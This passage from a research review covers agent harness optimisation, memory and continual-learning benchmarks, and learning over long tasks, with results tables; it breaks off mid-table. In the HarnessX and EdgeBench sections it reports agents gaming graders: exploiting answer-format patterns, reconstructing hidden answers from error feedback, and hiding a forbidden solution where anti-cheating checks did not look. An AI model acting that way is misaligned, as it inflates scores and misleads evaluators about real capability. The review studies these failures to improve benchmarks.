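They conclude that the gains come from tools, middleware and memory, and that general advice in a prompt does not help by itself. That fits Rodionov's finding that a few lines of code worked better than a written instruction to restart a game. But out of 89 tasks, the four components changed the number solved by only about +5, +3, +2 and −2. Identical runs can differ by that much, so the components could rank differently if somebody repeated the test.

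The three positive changes add up to 11.1 points, more than the full harness gained. On the 30 hard tasks, memory alone scored 63.3% and the full harness 53.3%. Lin and colleagues explain that the memory, the middleware and the prompt all push the model to check its work before finishing, so together they cause repeated checks that use up turns a long task needs. If they are right, an optimiser that keeps adding edits will run into diminishing returns even when each edit is sound.

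### New tasks and other models

To test whether the gains on Terminal-Bench carried over to a different kind of task, Lin and colleagues ran the finished harness on SWE-bench Verified without further edits. It solved 75.6% of the 500 tasks, two more tasks than the starting harness (75.2%), and used 12% fewer tokens. The gain in accuracy therefore mostly failed to carry over, but some of the gain in efficiency did.

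The harness was built with GPT-5.4 but also helped other models. On Terminal-Bench 2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 10.1 points, Qwen-3.6-Plus 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.1. GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 points when its reasoning setting was lower or higher than during optimisation. Lin and colleagues suspect that the harness's step budget and time limits suited only the original setting.

These other models attempted the same 89 tasks used to develop the harness, so the gains could come partly from lessons about those tasks, which would help any model. The experiment also moved the harness only to models released at about the same time. Measuring how much of an adaptation survives an upgrade would require moving the harness from GPT-5.4 to its successor.

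### Optimising the same agent twice

New kinds of failure keep appearing in deployment, so a company would want to run its optimiser repeatedly. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested whether a second round of optimisation adds to the gains from the first. They gave each of three optimisers the same starting agent, based on GPT-5.5, and 200 runs to improve it on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They then tested each improved agent, without further changes, on those tasks and ten new ones. Finally, they gave each optimiser another 200 runs to improve its agent on all 22 tasks.

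The three optimisers were GEPA, Meta Harness and RELAI-VCL. All three authors work at RELAI.ai, which makes RELAI-VCL. They have published the resulting agents, so others can check the scores.

| Agent | 12 tasks after round one | All 22 tasks after round one | All 22 tasks after round two | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% | 58.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
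| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% | 66.0% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% | 76.4% |

Wang and colleagues call the last column the "lifelong average". They say gains compound if the first round also helps with new tasks and the second round then adds more. By that standard, only RELAI-VCL's gains compounded, which they attribute to regression control, meaning the rejection of edits that break something the agent could already do.

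Suppose an agent passes six of ten tasks, and an edit would fix three more but break one. An optimiser that compares only totals accepts the edit, because the agent would then pass eight. Over many rounds, an agent edited this way may keep losing old abilities as it gains new ones. RELAI-VCL rejects the edit and searches for one that fixes the new tasks without breaking the old one. Wang and colleagues suggest that an edit that breaks no old tasks is also less likely to be a shortcut for one task, and so more likely to help with unfamiliar ones.

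GEPA's prompt contains examples of such shortcuts. It grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first round and 195 after the second, and much of the new text was lessons about individual named tasks. RELAI-VCL instead added a set of checks before the agent may finish and a step that classifies the type of task.

The differences are too small to support the explanation firmly. Each agent had two attempts at each task, so one successful attempt adds 2.3 percentage points on the set of 22 tasks. GEPA fell below the unoptimised agent by one successful attempt. RELAI-VCL gained two successful attempts in the second round and finished two ahead of GEPA.

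Excluding the first 12 tasks from the middle column leaves the ten new tasks, which test whether the first round's edits generalise. On these, the unoptimised agent passed 10 of 20 attempts, GEPA's agent 7, RELAI-VCL's 13 and Meta Harness's 14. RELAI-VCL's lead in that column therefore comes from the tasks it had already been optimised on. Meta Harness, which did not use regression control, did about as well as RELAI-VCL on the new tasks.

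RELAI-VCL could also edit prompts, tools, memory and code, whereas GEPA could edit only prompts. Its lead may come from that freedom rather than from its no-regression rule. Separating the two explanations would require running RELAI-VCL without that rule, which Wang and colleagues didn't do. Their account of Meta Harness's fall from 68.2% to 59.1% is inconsistent. They describe an edit it accepted in the second round, which shortens repetitive terminal output, but they also write that every candidate was worse than the existing agent. If so, an optimiser that keeps only improvements should have kept the existing agent.

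### Why regression control is not enough

Regression control is also useful because the model editing a harness may not foresee which tasks its edits will break. In Lin and colleagues' system, the editing model correctly predicted 51.4% of the tasks its edits would fix but only 11.1% of those they would break.

*HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, describes an optimiser with such a test, which rejects any edit that makes a previously solved task fail. Scores still fell sharply in some experiments. With GPT-5.4 on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, the score peaked at 73.8% in the fourth round and ended at 49.5% after 15 rounds. On 55 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the same model's score rose from 45.5% to 63.6% by the third round, then fell to 50.9% two rounds later.

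The test missed gradual damage because it counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. If an edit lowers the agent's chance of success on a task from 90% to 60%, the agent will still solve it at least once in two attempts 84% of the time, down from 99%. Such edits usually pass, and the losses add up. In a test of customer-service conversations for a telephone company, the optimiser added a reminder to the harness in each of five consecutive rounds. The sixth reminder conflicted with earlier ones, and the score fell by 14 points in one round. More attempts per task would make the test more sensitive but would cost more.

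One remedy in *HarnessX* was to use more than one harness. If an edit helped some tasks and hurt others, the optimiser created a second version and sent each task to the version with the better record on similar tasks. On GAIA, the score reached 87.4% in the fourteenth round and did not decline afterwards. But every round used the same 103 questions, so the optimiser had many chances to learn which version suited each question. A product would have to choose a version for new requests.

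An optimiser can also raise the score without improving the agent. In one run on GAIA, a new search tool raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 74.8% to 79.6%. The run records showed that the agent had passed some of the additional questions without finding the information, by exploiting patterns in the answer format that the grader accepted. The optimiser detected the problem two rounds later and restricted the tool.

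### Weak and strong models

A weaker model has more failures that a harness could prevent, but it may also be less able to follow a complicated harness. *HarnessX* tested three models on five benchmarks, and its results favour the view that weak models benefit. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained most on household tasks in a simulated home, where it rose from 53.0% to 97.0%, and on GAIA. On SWE-bench Verified, it tied with GPT-5.4:

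| Model | Starting harness | Best evolved harness | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.4% | 87.3% | 10.9 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 63.6% | 18.2 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.6% | 41.8% | 18.2 | 0.84 |

On coding tasks, the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained many fewer points than the other two. All three gained about the same in logits, so the difference in points may only reflect how little room Sonnet had left to improve. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not always gain the most. It gained 13.0 points on a shopping benchmark, the least of the three, and only 1.1 on customer-service conversations, though it had started there at 93.5%. In Lin and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also started lowest but gained less than DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

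All the gains in *HarnessX* are calculated from the best score in up to 15 rounds, with two attempts allowed, on the same tasks that guided the edits. They show how far an optimiser can fit a harness to known tasks, but are little evidence of how it would perform on new ones.

Editing the harness raised the smallest model's scores until they levelled off at about 37% on GAIA and 49% on the shopping benchmark. When the Darwin Agent Team also trained the model's weights on the same run records, the best scores rose to 41.7% and 54.0%. They argue that a harness can give a model the right tools and information but not the reasoning needed to use them.

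The model that edits the harness matters as well as the one that runs in it. In these experiments Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model than Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the edits. If a company used a new model to rewrite the harness of an older, cheaper one, the older agent would improve without any change to its weights. The four-score grid would count all of that gain as adaptation, although it depended on a new model. A study of automatic optimisation should therefore report which model made the edits and, ideally, repeat the optimisation with an older model writing them.

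## Memory and learning from one task to the next

An agent can improve from one task to the next without anyone editing its harness if it keeps notes on finished work and uses them later. Stored lessons were the most useful component of Lin and colleagues' optimised harness, but they came from repeated attempts at the same tasks, whereas a deployed agent usually does each task once. Researchers measure what an agent learns from earlier tasks by running it on the same set of tasks with and without that experience.

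### How a finished task becomes a memory

A simple memory system built by Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, works in five steps:

1. **Record.** The agent attempts a task, and the system saves the model's reasoning, its commands and their results. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded.
2. **Select.** The system reduces the record to one of four formats. A trajectory keeps every command and result, a workflow keeps only the reusable commands, a summary explains why the attempt succeeded or failed, and an insight states a general lesson without naming particular files.
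3. **Store.** The system saves each memory with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. **Retrieve.** Before a new task, the model writes a short plan, and the system finds the three memories whose embeddings are most similar to the plan's.
5. **Apply.** The harness puts those three memories in the prompt, and the model decides how to use them.

Each step can fail. If the judge mistakes a failed attempt for a success, the agent stores a bad example. If the system keeps too much detail, the agent may copy steps that don't suit the new task. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, the agent followed a saved sequence of commands from a house-price exercise too literally, and the run ended in an error. Stored notes can become outdated when the code changes. Retrieval can return a memory that resembles the new task only on the surface, such as a routine for writing files in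 R when the task is in C++.

Retrieval is hard to improve. Kim and colleagues had a language model pick the best three of 20 candidate memories and, separately, rewrite the memories to fit the new task. Both methods did better than using no memory but worse than plain similarity search.

Even a sound, relevant note can do harm when the agent applies it. Some agents that retrieved advice about testing ran superficial checks of their own, became confident in a wrong solution and missed part of the specification.

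### Measuring what an agent has learned

Most benchmarks test memory poorly because their tasks have little in common. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences in which earlier tasks reveal something useful for later ones. Its six domains are fixing bugs, querying a database, monitoring radio signals, studying a fictional disease, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker. In the database task, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about product data with obscure column names. Prices are in cents for one product group and in dollars for the others. An agent that remembers this needs fewer queries later, but a change to the database halfway through makes some of its knowledge wrong.

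Asawa and colleagues run each agent with its accumulated experience (stateful) and without it (stateless). They define the normalised gain as

gain = (*r*_stateful − *r*_stateless) / (*r*_max − *r*_stateless)

where *r* is the average reward per task and *r*_max is the highest average possible. Suppose an agent averages 0.40 when it starts each task afresh and 0.55 with its history, and the maximum is 1. Its gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%. An agent that goes from 0.80 to 0.85 also has a gain of 25%, because memory removed a quarter of its shortfall. A high gain therefore means that an agent learned a lot, not that it performs well.

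Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gain across the six domains, 25.4%, with its full history in context and no dedicated memory system. Almost half of that average comes from sales forecasting, where the gain was about 71%. The average gain across the other five domains was about 16%.

### Full history, notepad, retrieval and playbook

Asawa and colleagues tested four kinds of memory with GPT-5.4. The second-to-last column is calculated from the totals they report for the bug-fixing task.

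| Memory | What the agent keeps | Gain, all six domains | Gain, bug fixing | Cost of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | The whole conversation, until the context window is full | 20.1% | 7% | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Notes that the model updates at every turn | 7.8% | 6% | $14.30 |
| Retrieval (Mem0) | Extracted facts, of which the ten most relevant return at each step | 20.2% | 27% | $18.30 |
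| Playbook (ACE) | A collection of lessons, updated after each task | 8.6% | 18% | $62.80 |

They conclude that the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, it did outperform the notepad and the playbook, but Mem0 matched it at the same cost. On bug fixing, Mem0 and the playbook both had larger gains than the full history.

Keeping the full history lets the model use the original evidence instead of a summary that may have left out the important part. But it only works while the history fits in the context window. The sequences here had between 12 and 120 tasks, and a team that uses an agent every day for a year would need some way to select which history to include. With Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code, which automatically shortens long conversations, had a gain of 23.9%, close to the gain from full history.

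The systems also responded differently when conditions changed. Asawa and colleagues split the gain into stability, the gain on the first task after a change, and plasticity, the gain on the tasks that follow. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the most stability. The playbook and GPT-5.4's full history had almost none, so they helped mainly once the agent had seen the new conditions.

Agents that kept information did not always use it well. In the sales task, one agent forecast flat sales of a king-size bed frame in New York in response to a single year's feedback. A year later it forecast growth of about 16% a year for the same product. In the disease task, an agent on its fifteenth study gave the same survival estimate to 28 of the 36 patient groups, although earlier studies had provided evidence about how the groups differed.

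### Nineteen bugs in two repositories

The bug-fixing task has nine issues from one Python project, tablib, followed by ten from another, tenacity. An agent earns 1 point for solving an issue in one step, 0.75 for solving it in 11 of the 40 allowed steps, and nothing for failing. A higher total reward may therefore come from faster fixes, more fixes or both.

Sonnet 4.6 with full history, the top system in Asawa and colleagues' tests, earned 9.8 of 19 points on this task, compared with 7.1 without the history. It gained about 23% of the points it had missed without history, close to its average across the six domains. Asawa and colleagues describe this gain as minimal, but their totals suggest it was larger. If the system solved the same issues both times, it saved about six steps per issue.

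The newer and larger Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6, both on this task and across all six domains (19.5% compared with 25.4%). The bug-fixing totals for the two models form a grid of four scores:

| | Without history | With history | Gain from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.1 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Gain from Opus 4.7 | 1.8 | 0.6 | |

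Averaged over both orders of making the two changes, memory accounts for 2.1 points of the total improvement and the change of model for 1.2. The interaction was −1.2 points, meaning that the two changes together gained less than the sum of their separate gains. This is probably because Opus found its way around the code faster to begin with and had less to learn from earlier issues.

This is weak evidence about successive models, though. Sonnet and Opus are different product lines, and the interaction has a standard error of at least 0.95 points. The true error is larger, because Asawa and colleagues repeated the stateful runs five times but ran each stateless baseline only once. With GPT-5.4, those baselines ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 points across the four memory systems, although none of them used memory. Mem0 had the lowest baseline, and its gain would be 1.1 points instead of 3.0 if measured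 against the highest.

### Ordered tasks outside programming

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested agents on longer sequences of tasks in healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work. Each sequence had 100 tasks, ordered from easy to hard so that skills from earlier tasks could help with later ones. After every task, the agent received the evaluator's feedback and could write or revise skill files. Agents did better working through the sequence this way than starting each task afresh in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and domain.

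The average improvement was 16.9% relative to the baseline, or 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 14% of the possible remaining gain, so the 16.9% isn't directly comparable with the 25.4% from Continual Learning Bench. Opus 4.7 again started highest and gained least (0.058), but weaker models did not always gain more. The much older GPT-4o gained 0.077, less than the 0.098 gained by GPT-5.3-Codex.

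Guan and colleagues also tested whether the skill files caused the improvement. In three domains, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.466 when it started afresh, 0.602 with skill files, and 0.605 when it kept the history and feedback but could not write skills. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing earlier work and the feedback on it. The skill files helped on tasks that required an exact answer or procedure, but the agent did better without them on open-ended tasks.

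GPT-4o wrote 384 skills across the five domains and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205, yet GPT-4o used its skills less often. Guan and colleagues suggest that the weaker model kept a separate skill for each narrow case instead of combining related ones, which leaves more files to search.

These agents received feedback after every task, and the agents in Asawa and colleagues' sales task saw a score after each forecast. Agents in the disease task received no scores between studies. A deployed coding agent may also work without such feedback, since a developer may accept a faulty patch without comment.

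### Lessons from one kind of coding to another

Kim and colleagues measured how memory affects success in coding. They tested GPT-5-mini on up to 100 tasks from each of six benchmarks, giving it memories only from the other benchmarks. The agent therefore couldn't have seen the answers, but it also couldn't learn the layout of a particular project.

With insights, the average score rose 3.7 points, from 52.3% to 56.0%. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 2.6 points and Qwen3-Coder 1.8. These scores count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5-mini gained 4 points by that measure but only 1 point in the average success rate of a single attempt. The largest gain, 8.3 points on a machine-learning benchmark, probably represents one more solved task, since the scores are consistent with a set of 12 tasks.

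More general memories worked better. Trajectories added 1.1 points, workflows 1.5, summaries 2.3 and insights 3.7. Kim and colleagues examined the tasks that agents failed without memory but solved with it, and found that only 5.5% of the benefit came from reusing an algorithm from elsewhere. Most came from working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it and testing a fix before submitting it. A newer model already trained in these habits would gain less from the same memories.

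The study also gives an early measure of carry-over, the share of a benefit that remains after a change of model. On three benchmarks, GPT-5-mini's memories raised its own single-attempt score by 2.8 points. The same memories raised DeepSeek's score by 1.5 points and Qwen's by 1.1, so the carry-over was 54% and 39%. DeepSeek's memories raised its own score by 2.5 points but GPT-5-mini's by only 0.3, a carry-over of 12%. These gains are so small that chance could change the percentages a lot. The three models also come from different companies, and a model might make better use of memories from its predecessor at the same company.

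### Forgetting and transfer

An agent that adds new notes may become worse at work it used to do well. Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal (2025), in *SWE-Bench-CL*, adapted measures of this from research on continual learning. They arranged 273 tasks from SWE-bench Verified into eight sequences, one per project, and proposed retesting the agent on all its earlier tasks after each new one. If *a*ᵢ,ⱼ is the success rate on task *j* after the agent has worked through task *i*, *a*₀,ⱼ is its success rate with no experience, and the sequence has *N* tasks, the main measures are:

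- **Forward transfer:** the average of *a*ᵢ,ᵢ₊₁ − *a*₀,ᵢ₊₁, or how much earlier tasks help with the next one.
- **Backward transfer:** the average of *a*_N,ᵢ − *a*ᵢ,ᵢ, or how much later tasks change performance on earlier ones.
- **Forgetting:** the average drop from the agent's best score on a task, up to the point when it worked on that task, to its score at the end.

Suppose an agent would fix the fifth bug 20% of the time with no experience and 50% of the time after working on the first four. The fifth bug then contributes 30 points to forward transfer. If the agent could fix the second bug 80% of the time right after working on it but only 60% at the end of the sequence, that bug contributes −20 points to backward transfer. These measures require many tests. Testing the agent after each task on that task and all earlier ones takes 1,275 tests for a 50-task sequence, before any repeats.

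Joshi and colleagues combine two of these quantities into a single score. Plasticity *P* is the average success rate on each task right after the agent has worked on it, and stability *S* is one minus forgetting. The score is their harmonic mean, 2*PS* / (*P* + *S*), so an agent that never forgets but rarely solves anything still scores low.

The first runs did not show that memory helps on these sequences. Pass rates were generally below 8.5%, and agents with memory did about as well as those without, or slightly worse. The test software didn't suit the tasks, so most attempts failed and the memory filled up with records of failed attempts. The full experiment remained a proposal.

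Their analysis of the tasks suggests a limit on what memory can add. Depending on the project, only 13% to 59% of tasks changed files that another task also changed, and the fixes had little text in common. Joshi and colleagues also put an unrelated bug and its fix before a new task. This considerably changed the wording of the model's answers, but they didn't check whether the new answers were worse.

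### Guidance written by people and by agents

People can write down what an agent needs to know, or ask it to describe the project before it starts work, instead of waiting for it to build up a memory. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, using four combinations of model and harness. They had agents write instruction files for 300 SWE-bench tasks and collected 138 new tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had already written such files.

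Files written by agents lowered the resolve rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks, but neither change was statistically significant. Files written by developers raised it by 2.4 points. This wasn't significant either (*p* = 0.21), and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6. The developers' files did significantly better than the agents' files (*p* = 0.038). Agent-written files also increased the cost by 20% to 23%, because the agents followed the instructions and did more testing and exploring.

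Repository overviews, which model providers recommend, didn't help. An agent that can search the code gains little from a description of it. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the agent couldn't find in the project's documentation, such as unusual conventions. Hidden tests rarely check conventions, so a file that lists them can be useful to a team without raising the resolve rate.

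Expert-written skill files had a much larger effect in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). On 87 tasks from eight fields, they raised the average pass rate of 18 combinations of model and harness from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the 16 software engineering tasks, the pass rate rose less, from 37.6% to 49.2%. Li and colleagues suggest the gain is smaller because models already know more about programming than about fields such as scientific signal processing.

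These gains are probably larger than a typical user would see. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they gave agents a small set of relevant skills for each task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance fell substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load, and fell further when irrelevant skills were mixed in.

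Three agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills, while expert-written skills raised their scores by 18 to 25 points. Sometimes the agent never opened the files it had written, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes the files contained errors stated with confidence. The size of the loss is uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that the set of tasks has changed between versions, so results from different versions aren't directly comparable.

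SkillsBench's results probably differ from Guan and colleagues' because its agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they could draw only on what the model already knew. Guan and colleagues' agents wrote theirs after seeing how they had done. The agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' study also lacked this feedback, because they wrote their files from the code alone. Neither that study nor SkillsBench shows that notes based on experience are useless.

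SkillsBench also offers a comparison between a model and its direct successor in the same harness, OpenHands:

| | No skills | Expert-written skills | Gain from skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7 | 54.1 | 8.4 |
| Gain from the newer model | 3.6 | 1.0 | |

Averaged over both orders of adding the skills and the new model, skills account for about 9.7 points and the new model for 2.3. The interaction is −2.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero with 261 attempts per score. For expert work of this kind, a good set of written procedures raised scores more than one model release did. But people wrote those procedures, and a team can get most of that gain only once for each kind of task.

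### When the code changes and the notes don't

Written guidance can also lose value over time. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the instruction files for AI tools had never changed after their first version. In a separate survey of 356 public repositories, 23% had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed.

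Outdated notes can lead an agent to write worse code than it would without them. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, a skill file for agents continued to list version 18 for 13 days. In another case, agents followed an old rule to store amounts of money as decimal fractions, which can cause rounding errors, even though the existing code counted whole cents. The paper proposes a one-sentence instruction to follow the code when it conflicts with the documentation.

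Some outdated notes are easier to find than others. *Keeping Code-Aware LLMs Fresh* (2025) distinguishes changes to file names and locations, changes to formatting or comments, and changes to what the code does. A script can detect a note that mentions a missing file, but a change in what the code does may leave every name intact. *EA-Graph* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks its code against a reference version and records that the two agree. When one value in the reference's lookup table later changes, the note becomes false even though the project still compiles.

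Automatic memory can also return outdated information. If a function's name changes, the notes containing the old and new names are nearly identical, so a search by similarity returns both. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026) proposes a fixed rule that replaces the old value with the new one. A developer can also undo a change by restoring an earlier version of the code with one command, but *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that this doesn't remove the memories the agent formed from the abandoned version.

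Keeping notes up to date therefore takes continuing work. *Codified Context* (2026) reports that outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent restructuring at least twice. It introduces a tool that warns the agent at the start of a session if code has changed without a matching change to its documentation. Without such upkeep, a gain measured soon after an agent writes its notes may not last. The bug-fixing task in Continual Learning Bench uses issues that span at most a year for each project, so it tests the ageing of notes only over a short period.

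### Agents that work on their own code

An agent's earlier work also affects later tasks through the code it leaves behind. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 programming problems whose requirements grow in stages. At each stage the agent must extend its own earlier solution, so a poor design decision can make later stages harder. None of the 15 agents tested in March 2026 completed a whole problem, and the best passed 14.8% of the 196 stages.

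The agents' code became longer and more disorganised as they extended it. Compared with code from 473 human-written open-source Python projects, it was 2.3 times as verbose and scored twice as high on a measure of structural decay. The human-written projects also deteriorated over time, but less often and by smaller amounts.

The code is part of the user's project rather than part of the agent, so this decline doesn't count as negative adaptation under the definition used here. It could still cancel some of the benefit of memory, since an agent that knows a project well may also have made its code harder to work on. Continual Learning Bench can't measure this effect because it starts every issue from the human developers' version of the code.

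## Learning within a single long task

An agent can also learn while working on a task. Over several hours it may submit a solution, read the score, find out what went wrong and submit a better one. Under the definition used here, this counts as adaptation only if the agent keeps something for later tasks. Learning within a task still matters for the comparison with new models, because an agent that learns little from feedback during a task will have little worth saving.

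*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou et al., 2026), from ByteDance's AI research group Seed, is designed to measure this kind of learning. It has 134 tasks, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours. Human experts took an average of 57 hours on the tasks for which ByteDance recorded their times. Thirty-six tasks are in software engineering, such as rewriting the version-control program Git in the programming language Zig. The others cover science and machine learning, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games.

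### Local tests and a hidden judge

The agent works in an isolated copy of the project, where it can run local tests without limit. When it submits its files, a separate judge runs hidden tests and returns a score, sometimes with details such as which tests failed. The agent then revises its work and submits again after a waiting period. The test software also scores the files at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result. An agent's score at any moment is its best result so far, on a scale from 0 to 100.

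Zhu and colleagues tested five models, aiming for three runs per task. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, while Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in Claude Code.

An agent that can submit hundreds of times may learn to exploit the judge instead of solving the task. While the benchmark was in development, one agent used the errors reported on more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers to a fluid-dynamics problem. A lookup table of those answers scored the maximum of 1.0, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165. In a programming task, another agent moved a forbidden solution into a folder that the anti-cheating checks skipped, and passed 82 of 84 hidden tests. ByteDance revised or removed the affected tasks and limited the feedback. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these changes don't stop every such strategy, so some of the measured improvement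 may still come from exploiting the judge.

### A curve for the average of many tasks

Averaged over all the tasks, each model's score rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Zhu and colleagues describe the rise with a log-sigmoid curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*_max / (1 + (*t*_mid / *t*)^*β*)

Here *S*(*t*) is the average best score after *t* hours. The curve has three parameters:

- ***S*_max** is the ceiling that the score approaches. It describes the period studied, and a much longer run might exceed it.
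- ***t*_mid** is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, so a smaller value means faster progress.
- ***β*** determines how steeply the score rises around that midpoint when time is on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose the ceiling is 60 points, the midpoint is one hour and *β* is 0.7. The agent then scores 30 after one hour, 37 after two, 44 after four and 49 after eight. Another eight hours would add fewer than 4 points.

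Zhu and colleagues derive the curve by treating a score as many small units, such as individual tests passed. If *x* is the share of attainable units that the agent already has, the score grows according to

d*x* / d(ln *t*) = *β* *x*(1 − *x*)

The factor *x* is included because finished parts help with the rest. For instance, once a program compiles, the agent can run it and find other faults. The factor 1 − *x* is included because less remains to be gained as the work progresses. Time appears as a logarithm on the assumption that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of search needed by a constant factor.

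The close fit does little to confirm this explanation, though it is plausible. The log-sigmoid had a typical error of 0.390 points, and three other S-shaped curves had errors of 0.398 to 0.404. One of those, the Weibull curve, is what we would expect from repeated independent attempts with no learning. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't show which curve is right, and they prefer the log-sigmoid because of its proposed mechanism.

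The reported R² of 0.998 is also less surprising than it sounds, because a best-so-far score can't fall and averaging about 400 runs per model removes most of the irregularity. A flexible three-parameter curve should fit such data well.

As a harder test, Zhu and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour run and predicted the rest, with a typical error below 1 point for every model. But the models gained only 2.0 to 4.5 points after the sixth hour, so even a forecast of no further progress would have been fairly close. The curve also closely fitted longer runs of 28 hours (four models on 80 tasks) and 72 hours (two models on 18 tasks).

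### Why single tasks look different

A smooth average can come from tasks that don't improve smoothly. If each task's score jumped from 0 to 100 at a different moment, the average would still rise gradually. Many individual runs in EdgeBench have long periods without progress followed by sudden gains.

In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal from detector data. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours, but only 27 of its 224 submissions raised the best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump, from about 52 to 60, came between the fourth and fifth hours. The judge's feedback had shown that the agent's estimates of the source's motion were weak, and the agent corrected them.

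Software tasks differ just as much from one another. When GLM-5.1 had to restore missing parts of a large Rust program, its average score barely changed between two hours (24.8) and eight hours (25.2), then rose to 37.5 after ten. On a task that involved generating test data, Opus 4.8 reached 70.2 within four hours and made no further progress. A team therefore can't use the average curve to predict whether four more hours will help with a particular bug.

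The derivation also requires tasks to have similar midpoints and learning speeds. Zhu and colleagues point out that a mixture of fast and slow tasks would still give a smooth average, but the parameters fitted to it would partly depend on which tasks the benchmark contains. The parameters from EdgeBench may therefore not apply to a company's own mix of work.

### One continuous run or six fresh starts

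An agent's best score can rise over time because the agent learns or because it has more chances to succeed by luck. To separate these explanations, Zhu and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks under two conditions, each allowing 12 hours per task. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files, feedback and history. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, and only the best result counted.

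The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the six fresh starts averaged 36.1. Both conditions had the same total time, so the 6.9-point difference is the study's clearest evidence that accumulated experience helps.

That difference may not all come from learning in the usual sense. The continuous agent kept its unfinished program as well as information about what had failed. An agent that restarts every two hours has to rebuild the basics each time, and two hours may be too short for work that takes an expert several days. The test also used only one model, so it can't show whether newer models benefit more from experience.

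Another experiment gives some idea of where the useful experience is stored. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on 14 tasks in the Ralph loop, a setup that regularly starts a new session in the same project folder. Each new session lacks the earlier conversation but can read the project's files and a progress file with the agent's notes and the judge's feedback. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 in the Ralph loop and 42.6 in the ordinary continuous setup. GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1, respectively.

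Losing the conversation therefore did no visible harm on average when the agent kept its files and notes. Scores on single tasks rose or fell by as much as 24 points, so small benefits or losses could have gone unnoticed. If the result holds, much of what an agent learns during a long task is already in a form it could save. The result does not show whether those notes would help with a different task.

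### The effect of a longer context window

A larger context window holds more of the model's earlier work before the harness has to shorten it. Zhu and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens on 42 tasks. The larger window added 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve.

The larger window's advantage was there by the second hour and then shrank slightly. It should have grown as the history grew if the larger window mainly helped the agent remember a long history. One possible reason for this pattern is that the smaller window already fills up within two hours. The agent can also save information in files, which may make up for some of what the harness drops later.

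Both conditions used the same weights, so a company that permanently enlarged the context window of an existing model would be updating the harness. The update would raise its costs. Epoch AI calculates that 900,000 tokens of cached context cost nine times as much as 100,000, or 18 times if the provider doubles its price for long contexts. By default, Codex shortens the context before it reaches 272,000 tokens.

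The size of the context window also affects comparisons between models. In the main experiment, Opus 4.8 mostly had a window of 1 million tokens, while GPT-5.5 had 256,000. Opus led by 2.9 points after 12 hours, which is less than the gain from the larger window in the separate test, so its lead may come from the window size rather than the model.

### Two models after two and twelve hours

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 ran in the same harness with the same window size. Their published average scores can fill a grid of four, with extra working time in place of adaptation:

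| | After 2 hours | After 12 hours | Gain from 10 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
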